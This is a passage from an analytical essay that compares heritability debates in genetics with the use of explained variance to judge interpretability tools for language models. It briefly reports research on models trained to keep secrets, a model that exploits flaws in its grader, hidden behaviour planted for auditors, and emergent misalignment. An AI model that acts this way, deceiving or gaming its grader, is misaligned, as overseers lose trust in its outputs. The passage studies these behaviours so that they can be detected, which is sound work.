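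Suppose two genotypes both do better as the temperature rises, but one has a steeper curve, so the curves cross in the middle of the range. Averaged over all temperatures, neither genotype is superior. But if the population lives mostly in the cold, the genotype with the flatter curve will nearly always do better. An analysis of variance will then find a strong effect of genotype and very little interaction, although over the full range there is no overall effect of genotype and a strong interaction. A farmer who used this result to choose a genotype for a hot region would get the worse crop.

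Crossing curves also undermine a common explanation of what the shares mean. Jensen described the environmental variance as the amount that would remain if all genetic differences were removed. Lewontin shows that removing a source of variance can increase the total. If everyone moves to an environment where the genotypes differ more than usual, the variance can go up even though the environment no longer varies. The result depends on the curves and the environment chosen, and the shares of variance contain neither.

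Lewontin presented real curves of how well larvae of the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura* survived at 16.5, 21 and 25.5 °C, based on measurements that Theodosius Dobzhansky and Boris Spassky published in 1944. Each strain had two identical copies of a fourth chromosome taken from a wild population, and the chromosome differed from strain to strain. A few strains did badly at every temperature, but most did much better at some temperatures than at others, and many of the curves crossed. This is good evidence that norms of reaction can cross, but weaker evidence about how often they do in nature, because wild flies rarely have two identical copies of a whole chromosome.

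When the curves are parallel, Lewontin accepts that the analysis of variance reveals how a trait depends on its causes. The effects of genotype and environment are then additive, so a change of genotype makes the same difference in every environment and the mix of environments no longer matters. He complains that researchers tend to assume additivity without showing it. Some appeal to simplicity, which he regards as a prejudice. Others cite the small interaction in their own data, but crossing curves can look nearly parallel over a narrow range of environments, so a small interaction in one population is weak evidence about other environments. He is especially scathing about a diagram of Jensen's, for which he says there was "not a scintilla of evidence". It shows the IQ of every genotype rising smoothly as the environment gets richer, with the superior genotypes always on top.

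Lewontin notes that a trait can have a heritability of 1 and still change completely when the environment changes, which is why inherited disorders of metabolism can be treated. *Genetics and educational attainment* gives the example of eyesight. In a population where few children have glasses, handing them out could help a great deal even if the heritability of eyesight were nearly 100%. Lewontin allows that the analysis of variance can help predict the effects of selection and reconstruct its history, provided it separates additive from nonadditive genetic variance. He considers both tasks academic for humans, and ends by suggesting that geneticists "stop the endless search for better methods of estimating useless quantities".

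### Differences in an actual population

Calling a share of variance "useless" is too strong if it means that the share never answers a causal question. The philosopher Elliott Sober agreed with Lewontin that the analysis of variance cannot apportion responsibility for one organism's traits. But Northcott (2006) recounts in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* that Sober thought different sciences understand apportionment differently. A physicist can say how much of a particle's acceleration comes from gravity and how much from electricity, because each force would produce its part if it acted alone. A biologist can't do this for the height of one corn plant, but may be able to say that differences in fertilizer affected the variation in height across a field more than differences in genes did.

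Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, developed a related idea to explain why biologists single out genes when many other things in a cell are equally necessary. He distinguishes potential difference makers, which would change the outcome if they varied, from actual difference makers, which did vary in a population and caused the differences in outcome. In classical experiments on fruit flies, eye color depended on many molecules, but only one gene varied between the flies, so that gene was the actual difference maker. This was a fact about those flies and didn't depend on anyone's interest in genes.

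Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, replied that researchers' interests come in earlier, when they choose the population. A different set of flies might have lacked some protein needed for eye color, and that protein would then have been the actual difference maker. By choosing which flies to study, the researcher partly chooses which causes can qualify. This seems right, but Northcott agrees that once the population is fixed, it is a matter of fact which variable made the difference in it, and this is what a defender of heritability needs. A share of variance can therefore describe something real about a population, provided we remember that someone chose the population.

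Lu and Bourrat answer the charge of locality in much the same way. They consider it legitimate to ask what explains the variation in one population, even though the answer may not hold elsewhere. They also think the charge of tautology is misplaced. It would matter if heritability were supposed to reveal how genes produce a trait, but the analysis of variance is used to find the sources of differences.

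### Whether interactions are large in practice

The philosopher Neven Sesardic has been the most combative defender of heritability. He accuses other philosophers of accepting Lewontin's conclusions with "a surprising lack of intellectual curiosity and analytical acuity". He disagrees with them partly about the facts. Norms of reaction could cross in principle without crossing for human traits in the environments where people actually live. If interactions in those environments are small, heritability comes close to measuring what its users want to measure, and an experiment on fruit flies at three temperatures is weak evidence that they are large.

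Lewontin would reply that an interaction can be small within the present range of environments and large outside it. This is true, but many policies only move people within that range, for instance by giving poor children the kind of school that rich children already have. Evidence from within the range is the relevant evidence for such policies. It helps much less with new treatments, which are meant to create environments that did not exist before. I.Q. researchers and their critics were often talking about different interventions, and neither could settle the matter by citing a single share of variance.

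Experiments can at least test how large interactions are. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites Douglas Wahlsten's experiments on animals and a long-running study by the psychologists Avshalom Caspi and Terrie Moffitt, which found interactions between genes and environment in antisocial behavior. Heritability researchers now mention the problem too. *The genetic and environmental composition of socioeconomic status in Norway*, which estimates shares of variance, warns that these shares may mislead about the importance of genes and environments if the two mainly interact.

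Defenders can also point out that norms of reaction are nearly impossible to obtain for people. Lewontin admitted this, since nobody can raise the same human genotype in a series of different environments. Taylor thinks the diagrams make the task look easier than it is, because putting temperature on the horizontal axis suggests that researchers already know which environmental factor matters and can measure it on a smooth scale. For something like school achievement, most of the research would go into finding the relevant factors. This is a serious objection to norms of reaction as a research program for human psychology, but the lack of a good alternative doesn't make heritability any more informative.

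### Northcott's alternative

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks that Lewontin's criticism didn't go far enough. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, uses an imaginary field with three breeds of plant and three fertilizers, in equal proportions:

| | Expensive fertilizer | Average fertilizer | Cheap fertilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified breed | 85 | 55 | 25 |
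| Normal breed | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Old breed | 75 | 45 | 15 |

Fertilizer accounts for 97% of the variance in height and breed for only 3%, but breed can still be the better purchase for a farmer with money for one improvement. Suppose the money would either convert the whole field to the modified breed or raise the share of plants on expensive fertilizer from a third to 40%, with the rest split equally between the other two fertilizers. The new breed would add 5 units to the average height and the fertilizer only 3. If the money could instead put half the field on expensive fertilizer, that would add 7.5 units and fertilizer would be the better purchase. The right choice depends on what the farmer can change and by how much, and the shares of variance are the same in both cases.

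This table has no interactions. Switching from the normal to the modified breed adds 5 units with any fertilizer, so the norms of reaction are exactly parallel. Lewontin thought the analysis of variance could be trusted only in this case, but even here the farmer would be wrong to rely on it.

Northcott proposes to measure the strength of a cause by the difference it makes against a stated alternative:

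strength of C = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is the level we compare it with, and W stands for background conditions, which we hold constant. For a modified plant on expensive fertilizer, the strength of the fertilizer relative to the average fertilizer is 85 − 55, or 30. The strength of the breed relative to the normal breed is 85 − 80, or 5. These comparisons follow the logic of a controlled experiment, and their results depend on C₀ and W.

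The formula applies to single plants, so Northcott rejects the common view that nobody can compare causes in an individual. He thinks people find that view compelling because they implicitly compare each cause with its total absence. The plant would have no height without genes and none without an environment, so each gets credit for all 85 units. Compared with more ordinary alternatives, fertilizer can matter more than breed, or breed more than fertilizer. Northcott disagrees with Lewontin less than it first appears. Two causes that each get credit for the full height don't have shares of it, and Lewontin's bricklayer example was only meant to show that such shares don't exist.

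Northcott makes two further criticisms that apply well beyond genetics. The analysis of variance measures effects on the spread of outcomes, whereas people usually care about their level. Replacing the fertilizers with three that were closer together in quality but helped the plants just as much on average would lower fertilizer's score. The analysis also measures each cause only relative to the total variation, so it can't show how much a cause matters in its own right. Northcott extends these criticisms to other ratios of variances, including r², the regression version of the FVE.

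Northcott's formula requires knowing what would have happened under other conditions, while the analysis of variance requires only data about what did happen. He defends this requirement by arguing that every controlled experiment relies on such comparisons, and that two cells of a table are often enough for one, whereas the analysis of variance needs the whole table. This defense works for crops but is less convincing where nobody can run the experiment, and there the formula mainly shows what is missing. Northcott also grants that variance is sometimes what matters, for example to a buyer who wants plants of uniform height.

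### When heritability has a causal reading

Lu and Bourrat try to specify what heritability measures in causal terms. They use structural causal modeling, a formal method for calculating the effects of an intervention, which it represents as setting a variable to a chosen value. In their first table of plants, setting every plant to genotype 1 reduces the variance from 41.7 to 16.7, a fall of 60%. Setting every plant to genotype 2 has the same result. The heritability of 0.6 is therefore the proportion by which the variance would fall if all the plants had the same genotype, whichever it was.

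Their second population has crossing norms of reaction:

| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genotype 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Genotype 2 | 27 | 20 | 13 | 20 |

The total variance is now 49.7 and the variance between genotypes is still 25, so the heritability is 0.50. But the variance would fall by 66% if every plant had genotype 1 and by only 34% if every plant had genotype 2, because genotype 2 is more sensitive to temperature. Hogben had raised this problem with Fisher in the 1930s, and Fisher conceded that the analysis of variance accounts for only additive effects.

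The heritability of 0.50 is the average of the two reductions, so it is the fall in variance we should expect if we picked one of the two genotypes at random and gave it to every plant. Lu and Bourrat doubt that this average is useful in causal reasoning. It has a meaning, but it doesn't describe any single intervention, and someone choosing between the two genotypes would want the separate figures.

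A causal reading also requires that genotypes and environments be independent. If plants with one genotype tend to end up at warmer temperatures, the correct figure depends on why. The genotype may influence where the plant grows, or some third factor may influence both. Lu and Bourrat show that these possibilities call for different calculations from the same data. In their example the answers differ by less than one percentage point, so the error is harmless there, but it could be larger in other cases. Choosing the right calculation requires knowledge of the causal structure that the data alone don't provide.

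Lu and Bourrat's result is compatible with Northcott's farmer example. When genes and environment have additive effects and vary independently, heritability correctly predicts how much the spread of heights would shrink if genetic differences disappeared. The farmer asked a different question, which was how to raise the average height.

### Red-haired children

Even when heritability passes these tests, it can be badly misleading about how a cause works. In his 1972 book *Inequality*, the sociologist Christopher Jencks imagined a society that bars red-haired children from school. *Lottery, luck, or legacy*, a review of Kathryn Paige Harden's book *The Genetic Lottery*, explains that genetic variants for red hair would count as genetic causes of low educational attainment in that society. A twin study would lead to the same conclusion, because identical twins have the same hair color and would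 either both go to school or both stay at home, while fraternal twins would sometimes differ. Schooling would therefore be more strongly correlated between identical twins than between fraternal twins, and the study would count that difference toward heritability.

Lewontin gives a real-world example in his 1974 paper. A gene that affects the metabolism of an amino acid may change skin color, which may lead to discrimination in hiring and then to a low income. In the equation, this would count as heritability of economic success.

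In Jencks's society, the heritability would be causally accurate, because a child kept out of school would have gone if they had different hair genes. The genes make a difference in the sense that Northcott's formula and Lu and Bourrat's interventions require. The discrimination is also a cause, and ending it would help the children at once, but it adds nothing to the variance as a separate factor because the same rule applies to everyone. A reader who knew only the heritability would therefore look for the problem in the children's brains.

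Harden answers that the genetic variants associated with educational attainment in real studies tend to lie near genes that are active in the brain. The review accepts this as a useful check. But by relying on knowledge of where genes are active, Harden also concedes that the variance share isn't enough on its own. Even activity in the brain wouldn't settle how changeable the outcome is. *Genetics and educational attainment* notes that genes may affect learning through motivation or time spent reading, which parents and teachers can influence.

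### What both sides accept

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes a loose consensus among philosophers of biology that heritability is misleading about the genetic causes of human traits. The entry presents this as an informal judgment, since nobody has surveyed the field. It lists Sesardic as a firm dissenter and Christopher Pearson and Omri Tal as more modest defenders of heritability. Some geneticists who work with newer methods, such as scores that add up the effects of many DNA variants, are also more optimistic about causal readings than most philosophers.

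Several narrower points are more widely accepted. Heritability describes a population, so a heritability of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of anyone's height or IQ comes from their genes. Behavior geneticists repeat this warning in their textbooks, although the philosopher Philip Kitcher complained that many of them went on talking as if they had forgotten it. The figure applies only to the range of genotypes and environments in which it was measured. A high value doesn't show that a trait is hard to change, and it doesn't show how genes produce the trait. Within those limits, narrow-sense heritability remains a standard tool for predicting the results of selection.

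Most defenders of a causal reading accept it only under certain conditions. Lu and Bourrat, who are sympathetic to the idea, conclude that the standard figure has a clear causal meaning only if the effects of genes and environments are additive and the two are independent. Lewontin had already allowed the exception for additivity in 1974. The remaining dispute is over how closely real populations meet these conditions, and whether anyone outside a breeding program needs to know the proportion by which variance would shrink.

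## The argument from reconstruction to understanding

Heritability supports a causal conclusion only with the help of further assumptions, such as additivity. The fraction of variance explained (FVE) needs even more help to support a conclusion about understanding. Probably few researchers would accept the whole argument if they saw it written down, but anyone who takes a high score to mean that we understand a model well is relying on something like this:

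1. A model's activations contain the information that the model goes on to use.
2. Squared distance weights this information as the model does, so whatever accounts for most of the variance also matters most to the model's output.
3. If a tool can rebuild an activation from a description, the description states the information in the activation truly and in a form that people can read.
4. The text on which researchers measure the score is representative of the cases we care about.
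5. Knowing what a model's activations represent amounts to understanding the model.

Therefore, the higher the FVE, the more of the model we understand.

An auditor doesn't need premise 5 in full. To find out whether a model represents its input as a possible test, an auditor may only need to know what its activations mean, not how the model computed them. But auditors depend heavily on premise 4, because the behavior they worry about is likely to be rare in ordinary text.

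Premise 1 is the safest, at least for a whole layer. Later layers have only the residual stream to work from, so the activations at one layer, taken at every position in the text, determine the model's predictions. Anthropic puts this more loosely in its announcement of natural language autoencoders (NLAs), saying that activations "encode Claude's thoughts". However, information that the model used early on may be hard to find in later layers. Bazzani and Mossing tried an NLA on versions of Qwen3-8B that keep a word secret. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", the NLA revealed the secret more reliably from early activations than from those at layer 24, even though it was trained only on layer 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found something similar in a model that exploits known flaws in the system that grades its answers. An NLA for a layer just before the middle mentioned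 the grading system, whereas NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual habits of the model but not the grading system. A high FVE at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee anything about what another layer contains.

*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives evidence against premise 2, suggesting that bringing activations close to a target may not reproduce the behavior that goes with it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* gives evidence against premise 3, describing an NLA that reconstructed activations nearly as well as others while 99.3% of its statements were implausible. The evidence against premise 4 is that changing only the length of the passages can shift a score, as it did for Pythia-160M. Premise 5 could be false even if the other four were true.

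### The comparison with heritability

The arguments about heritability carry over to the FVE if we match the terms as follows:

| Genetics | Interpretability |
|---|---|
| A trait, such as height | An activation |
| An organism's genotype | A description: the scores from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or the text from an NLA |
| The best guess of height from genotype | The rebuilt activation |
| A population of organisms in their environments | The text that produces the activations |
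| Heritability | FVE |

Lewontin's objection that shares of variance are local then casts doubt on premise 4. Northcott's example of a farmer challenges premise 2, because the farmer could do better by changing the cause with the smaller share of variance. Jencks's example of red-haired children challenges premise 5, because an accurate heritability estimate didn't show how their genes kept them out of school.

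The comparison fails because a plant's genotype and the temperature it grows in both help cause its height, while an SAE's scores and reconstruction error don't cause the activation. The SAE computes the scores from an activation the model has already produced, and the error is the activation minus the reconstruction. Lewontin argued that nobody can say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes, but every activation is exactly the sum of its reconstruction and its error. This also holds for NLAs. Lewontin's problem returns when the rest of the model computes an output from the activation, because the reconstruction and the error are then both causes of the output and may interact.

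Researchers also have much more control over a model than geneticists have over people. They can run the same model on the same text as often as they like and change a single direction in an activation while leaving everything else alone. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point out that researchers can control a model's training completely and intervene on every component. This control makes Northcott's measure of causal strength practical. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When researchers replaced the feature for Texas with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". In Northcott's formula, C₁ is Texas, C₀ is California and W is the rest of the computation. Defenders of heritability can reply to Lewontin that nobody can do such experiments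 on humans, but users of the FVE can do them on models.

The FVE is also easier to measure than heritability. Geneticists infer the heritability of human traits from the resemblance between relatives or from DNA markers, and the result depends on assumptions, such as how similar the environments of twins are. Interpretability researchers have both the original activations and the reconstructions, so they can calculate the error directly. Once they have fixed the formula and the kind of text, the remaining uncertainty is mostly sampling error. The FVE is therefore more trustworthy than most heritability estimates, but this doesn't make it a measure of understanding.

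### Describing states and understanding computation

Suppose an NLA's explanations quoted everything the model had read. The reconstructor, which contains the model's own early layers, could in principle process the quoted text and reproduce the original activation almost exactly, with a nearly perfect FVE. The explanations would be true and readable, but a reader would learn only what was in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this "input inversion" and find that their NLAs do it in part, sometimes quoting whole sentences. Their NLAs cannot do it completely because the texts they were trained on are longer than any explanation can be.

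More informative descriptions can still leave out the computation. A perfect description of one activation might mention "36 + 59" and a perfect description of a later one "95", without showing which of the many ways to add two numbers the model used. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs reveal what an activation encodes "at a point", but give no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms the model implements. Descriptions of every layer would narrow down the possible algorithms, but nobody can recover those descriptions from a single FVE.

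Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that a system can compute in an orderly way without having any states that an observer could easily interpret. The technique allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step corresponds to a step of an ordinary computation, but the intermediate states are in a format designed to be unreadable. The technique is too slow for many uses, which may be one reason to expect that trained networks will use simpler formats.

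Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) tested whether reading activations helps predict what a model will do. They had an AI investigator look for odd behavior in real conversations and edit the prompts to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. Karvonen and colleagues then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original transcript and asked whether a particular edit would change the behavior. In some trials, Claude could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

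None of the three tools improved the predictions, including when models from OpenAI and Google made them. The tools' descriptions almost always included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior. But when an edit changed the behavior, the NLA's text explicitly stated that the part of the prompt caused the behavior in only 0.6% of cases. Including a cause and its effect without connecting them is an example of the gap in premise 5.

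Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the connection is missing from the activations or whether current tools fail to extract it. Bazzani and Mossing found some support for the first possibility. They tested whether NLA explanations reveal that a misleading hint caused a model's wrong answer, meaning that the model would have answered differently without the hint. Neither training beyond the first 100 steps nor several improvements to the NLA's design changed the scores. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. This is plausible because an activation records one run, while the model's response to a different prompt depends on its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it transforms any input.

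Reading activations may still be useful despite this result. Nobody knows how well any predictor could have done in this experiment, and the same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behavior that researchers had planted in a model. In those cases, the planted content often stands out because it isn't in the prompt, so an auditor can notice it without knowing how it affects the output.

### Activations or weights

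*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that studying activations in isolation is likely to reveal "features of the activations" instead of features of the model. Suppose a model receives pairs of numbers that always fall on a complicated curve, but treats the two numbers as unrelated. Someone who analyzes its activations may find the curve and conclude that the model uses it, although the curve is only a fact about the data. In the discussion of the post, its defenders accept that this argument is not conclusive. The example still shows that a tool could get a higher FVE by describing structure that the model never uses.

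An alternative is to take apart the weights. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces. They train the pieces so that the model needs only a few of them for any one input, and removing any combination of the others, even the most damaging one, should leave the output unchanged. The method produced interpretable pieces for a small language model, including some that work across several attention heads, and the team used its understanding of the pieces to edit the model by hand. But that model has only four layers and 67 million weights, and even Qwen3-8B has over a hundred times as many weights.

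A commenter on the Apollo post makes a good case for studying activations anyway. Someone could know every weight of a program that distinguishes A from B and still not know whether it is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. Peng and colleagues offer a more practical defense. SAEs often do worse than simple methods at detecting or controlling a concept researchers already have in mind, but they are good at finding concepts nobody thought to look for. Auditors need this ability when they don't know what might be hidden in a model.

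The two approaches probably need to be combined. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) notes that finding a feature doesn't reveal which weights create it or use it. But a matrix of weights can be divided into pieces in many ways, and the weights alone don't show which pieces correspond to mechanisms the model uses. The paper therefore uses activations to guide the division. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) adds information about effects by measuring how much the neurons inside image classifiers contribute to the output. It reports that this reveals causal processes that activations alone cannot. An FVE for activations includes neither the weights nor these contributions.

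### What counts as understanding

Researchers have not agreed on a standard that a tool would have to meet. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". It also calls for work on how mechanisms form during training. We might want to understand that too, and no description of a finished model's activations would explain it.

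*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) holds that an ideal explanation describes a model in terms of computations over representations. It counts a pattern of activity as a representation only if the pattern carries information about something, the model uses that information, and the pattern can be wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) illustrates the last condition with a network that compares shapes. If two different shapes put the network into the state that normally goes with identical ones, it is natural to say that the network misrepresents them, and this may help explain why it gives the wrong answer. A good reconstruction is evidence that a description contains information about the activation, but not that the model uses this information or could be mistaken about it. On this account, a high FVE doesn't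 even establish what the model represents, which premise 5 takes for granted.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that after showing that a model uses some information, researchers should also work out what role each component plays, how the roles fit together and which parts of the explanation survive a change of conditions. Even an experiment may not settle a component's role. Temporarily silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, but birds that permanently lose the region later recover their song, so the immediate disruption doesn't show that the song comes from that region. In language models too, when researchers remove some attention heads, later components partly make up for the loss.

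Karvonen and colleagues use a less demanding standard, under which a good explanation helps people predict how the model will behave when the prompt changes. Meeting this standard doesn't require describing the activations. A predictor that sees only the transcript can partly meet it, and in their experiment it did as well as predictors with access to the model's internal states.

### Whether a high score is necessary

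A tool with a low FVE might still capture everything the model uses. The Apollo post describes a layer of ten neurons that a model uses to approximate the square of a number. The next step reads only one direction in the layer's ten-dimensional space and ignores the nine directions at right angles to it. If all ten had the same variance, a perfect description of the first direction would score 0.1, while a perfect description of the other nine would score 0.9 and leave out the only direction that affects the output.

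Lampinen and colleagues measured a small network that classifies its inputs by two properties, one easy to compute and one hard. The network is always right about both on new inputs. But in the last layer before the output, the easy property explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. A description that gave both properties would therefore score roughly 0.55, even though it would contain both of the network's answers. Leaving out the hard property would lower the score only to about 0.5, even though that property is half of what the network computes. Most of the remaining variance cannot affect the answers, because the output depends on only two directions in that layer.

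The residual stream of a language model is harder to divide into signal and noise. Many later layers read from it, at the same position and later ones, and a direction that is irrelevant to the next word may matter a paragraph later. Lampinen and colleagues also warn against ignoring variance altogether, since an analysis that gave every direction equal weight would mostly describe noise. A tool that scores 0.55 may have captured everything the model uses or missed something vital. To find out which, a researcher has to change the unexplained part of the activations and see whether the model behaves differently.

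## Why the score depends on the text it is measured on

Suppose the heights of the plants in a field have a genetic variance of 40 and an environmental variance of 60. Their heritability is 40/100, or 0.4. The farmer then spreads water and fertilizer more evenly, and the environmental variance falls to 10. Heritability is now 40/50, or 0.8, even though the genes affect height as they did before.

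The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is a ratio of averages over a chosen set of cases, so a different set can change it even if the tool stays the same. Geneticists have found that such changes can be large and have had some trouble explaining them.

### How long twins live

Twin studies usually put the heritability of human lifespan at 20% to 25%. Shenhar, Pridham and colleagues (2026), in *Heritability of intrinsic human life span is about 50%*, argue that this is low because many of the twins in old registries died of external causes such as accidents and infections. The registries rarely give a cause of death, so the researchers couldn't leave those twins out and instead built two mathematical models of mortality. In each model, people inherit a tendency to age faster or slower and also face some risk of death from external causes. The researchers adjusted the spread of these tendencies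 until the lifespans of simulated identical twins were as strongly correlated as those of real ones, then set the external risk to zero. For Danish twins born between 1870 and 1900, heritability rose from 0.23 to 0.57 in one model and 0.47 in the other.

External deaths lower heritability in two ways. They widen the gaps between identical twins' lifespans, because one twin may die of an infection at 25 while the other lives to 80. They also pull the average lifespans of different genotypes closer together, since a genotype that protects against the diseases of old age makes no difference to someone who dies young. So a change of environment can change the genetic variance too, which didn't happen in the farmer's field.

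Some real data support this. Shenhar and colleagues divided Swedish twins born from 1900 to 1935 into three groups by birth year. From the earliest group to the latest, estimated external mortality fell by a factor of three and the uncorrected heritability estimate roughly doubled. The data cover only about a thousand pairs, and much else changed in Sweden over those years, so this is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

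The study's full title says that heritability is about 50% "when confounding factors are addressed". The blogger dynomight, in *Heritability of human life span is about 50% when heritability is redefined*, objects that a fatal car accident is not a confounding factor. A model that leaves out such real deaths gives the heritability for a hypothetical world. Dynomight reads the study's own curves as showing about 40% at modern levels of external mortality. A preprint, *Omitted familial extrinsic risk inflates inferred intrinsic lifespan heritability*, adds that the models overestimate heritability if susceptibility to external causes of death also runs in families.

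The objection to the title seems right, but Shenhar and colleagues themselves write that heritability is "not a fixed quantity like the gravitational constant". Someone who wants to know why some Danes born in 1880 outlived others should use the lower figure, while someone deciding whether to look for genes that affect aging has reason to prefer the higher one, if the models are sound.

### Polygenic scores

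Researchers estimate heritability separately for each population, whereas they usually train an autoencoder once and apply it to all kinds of text. A polygenic score is a closer parallel to an autoencoder. To build one, geneticists use a large sample of people to estimate how strongly each of many DNA variants is associated with a trait. They then predict the trait in someone new by adding up the estimated effects of the variants that person carries. They usually evaluate the predictions with R-squared, the regression version of the FVE.

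Most of the people in these samples have European ancestry, and the scores are much less accurate for everyone else. Alemu, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes*, tested scores for about 50 traits in the UK Biobank, a health database of roughly half a million British residents. Compared with people of European ancestry, the average R-squared was about half as high for people of South Asian ancestry, a third as high for East Asian ancestry and a quarter as high for African ancestry. Scores for cognition and education did worst, keeping only 12% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

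Part of the reason is that many variants in a score don't affect the trait themselves but tend to be inherited along with a variant that does. This association can be strong in one population and weak in another. Alemu and colleagues attribute 82% of the loss in African ancestry to differences in these associations and in how common the variants are. The same differences explain only 34% of the loss in East Asian ancestry and 25% in South Asian ancestry, so something else must also matter.

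Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, removed most of the differences in ancestry by studying only the 337,536 unrelated people whom the UK Biobank classes as "White British". They set some people aside at random for testing and built scores from the others, with each group equally represented. R-squared for diastolic blood pressure was 1.15 times as high in women as in men. R-squared for body mass index was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest, and for years of schooling it was twice as high in the poorest quarter as in the richest, by an index of deprivation. This last difference is about as large as the average loss of accuracy between European and East Asian ancestry in earlier work.

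Mostafavi and colleagues found that heritability was the same or higher in the groups where the trait varied more. It should have been lower in those groups if, as the farmer's field suggests, genetic variance were the same in every group and only environmental variance differed. Their data fit better with the idea that the same variants matter in every group but have larger effects in some, although they don't claim to have settled the question. The schooling result is also complicated by the fact that education influences how well off people are later, so each quarter of the deprivation index contains a restricted range of schooling.

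R-squared can fall even when predictions become more accurate. In *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested polygenic scores on people increasingly distant genetically from the sample used to build them. For white blood cell count, R-squared dropped to nearly zero, but the average squared error of the predictions also got smaller. The same can happen with FVE. Reconstructions with a squared error of 8 have an FVE of 0.6 if the variance is 20, while reconstructions with half that squared error have an FVE of only 0.2 if the variance is 5.

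### Mixing easy and hard text

Imagine a tool that does well on web pages, with a squared error of 10 against a variance of 100, and badly on conversations, with an error of 60 against the same variance. If the average activation is the same for both kinds of text, the score depends on the mixture as follows:

| Share of conversations | Mean squared error | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 0.90 |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.875 |
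| 50% | 35 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 60 | 0.40 |

When conversations make up 5% of the text, the score is 0.875, and a reader can't tell from it that the tool reconstructs less than half of the variance in conversations.

In practice, the average activation probably differs between web pages and conversations, and this has a less obvious effect. If a share p of the tokens comes from conversations and D² is the squared distance between the two averages, the variance of the mixture is:

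variance = average variance within each kind + p(1 − p)D²

Suppose a tool has an error of 40 against a variance of 100 on both kinds of text, so it scores 0.6 on each. If D² is 400 and the mixture is half and half, the last term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 400, or 100. The total variance is then 200 and the error is still 40, so the tool scores 0.8 on the mixture, higher than on either kind of text alone.

The extra 0.2 comes from distinguishing conversations from web pages. A tool that identified the kind of text and always output the average activation for that kind would score 0.5 on this mixture. Anyone can see whether a text is a conversation, so explaining that half of the variance is of very little use to an auditor. The more varied the corpus, the more of the score can come from distinctions like this one. First tokens are an extreme case, because their activations are so far from all the others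 that leaving them out can remove most of the variance.

### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar text

Some mismatch between training and test text is routine. *Aligned Training* (2026), for instance, trains sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on The Pile and evaluates them on OpenWebText. Both are large general collections, so the mismatch is probably mild, whereas specialized text is a harder test.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs only on medical text. They collected about 195,000 questions and answers, mostly from medical entrance exams, and recorded activations at layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared their SAEs with Gemma Scope SAEs of matching dictionary size and number of active entries, which Google had trained on broad data. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more variance. Replacing the models' activations with the medical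 SAEs' reconstructions also harmed the models' predictions less.

O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to a dictionary's limited size. An SAE that covers all kinds of text uses most of its entries for patterns common to all of it, which leaves few for medicine. A medical SAE's features include infectious mononucleosis and hair cells in the ear, while the Gemma Scope features they list include the word "often" and the articles "a" and "an". These examples fit the explanation but were selected. The reconstruction errors also support it. A simple linear formula could predict more of Gemma Scope's error from the activation than of the medical SAE's, which suggests that Gemma Scope's error contained directions a dictionary could have included.

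They conclude that the field may have to give up on general-purpose SAEs. That goes further than the results support, since they don't include a test on general text, where the medical SAEs would presumably do worse. A higher FVE on medical questions shows that these SAEs describe Gemma's activations better on such questions. It doesn't show that they give us a better understanding of Gemma in general.

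For safety, the difference between general text and chat may matter more. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which Kissane and others found that SAEs trained on pretraining text had no features for refusing a request, while SAEs trained on chats did. This makes sense, because web pages contain few examples of an assistant declining to help. An SAE could have a high FVE on web pages and still lack any feature for refusal, one of a chat model's main safety behaviors.

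An SAE can still be useful on text unlike its training data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studies models that start to misbehave in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples. The researchers trained an SAE on activations from the base version of GPT-4o as it processed pretraining documents. They then applied the SAE to chats with later versions of the model, where it helped them find features that control the misbehavior.

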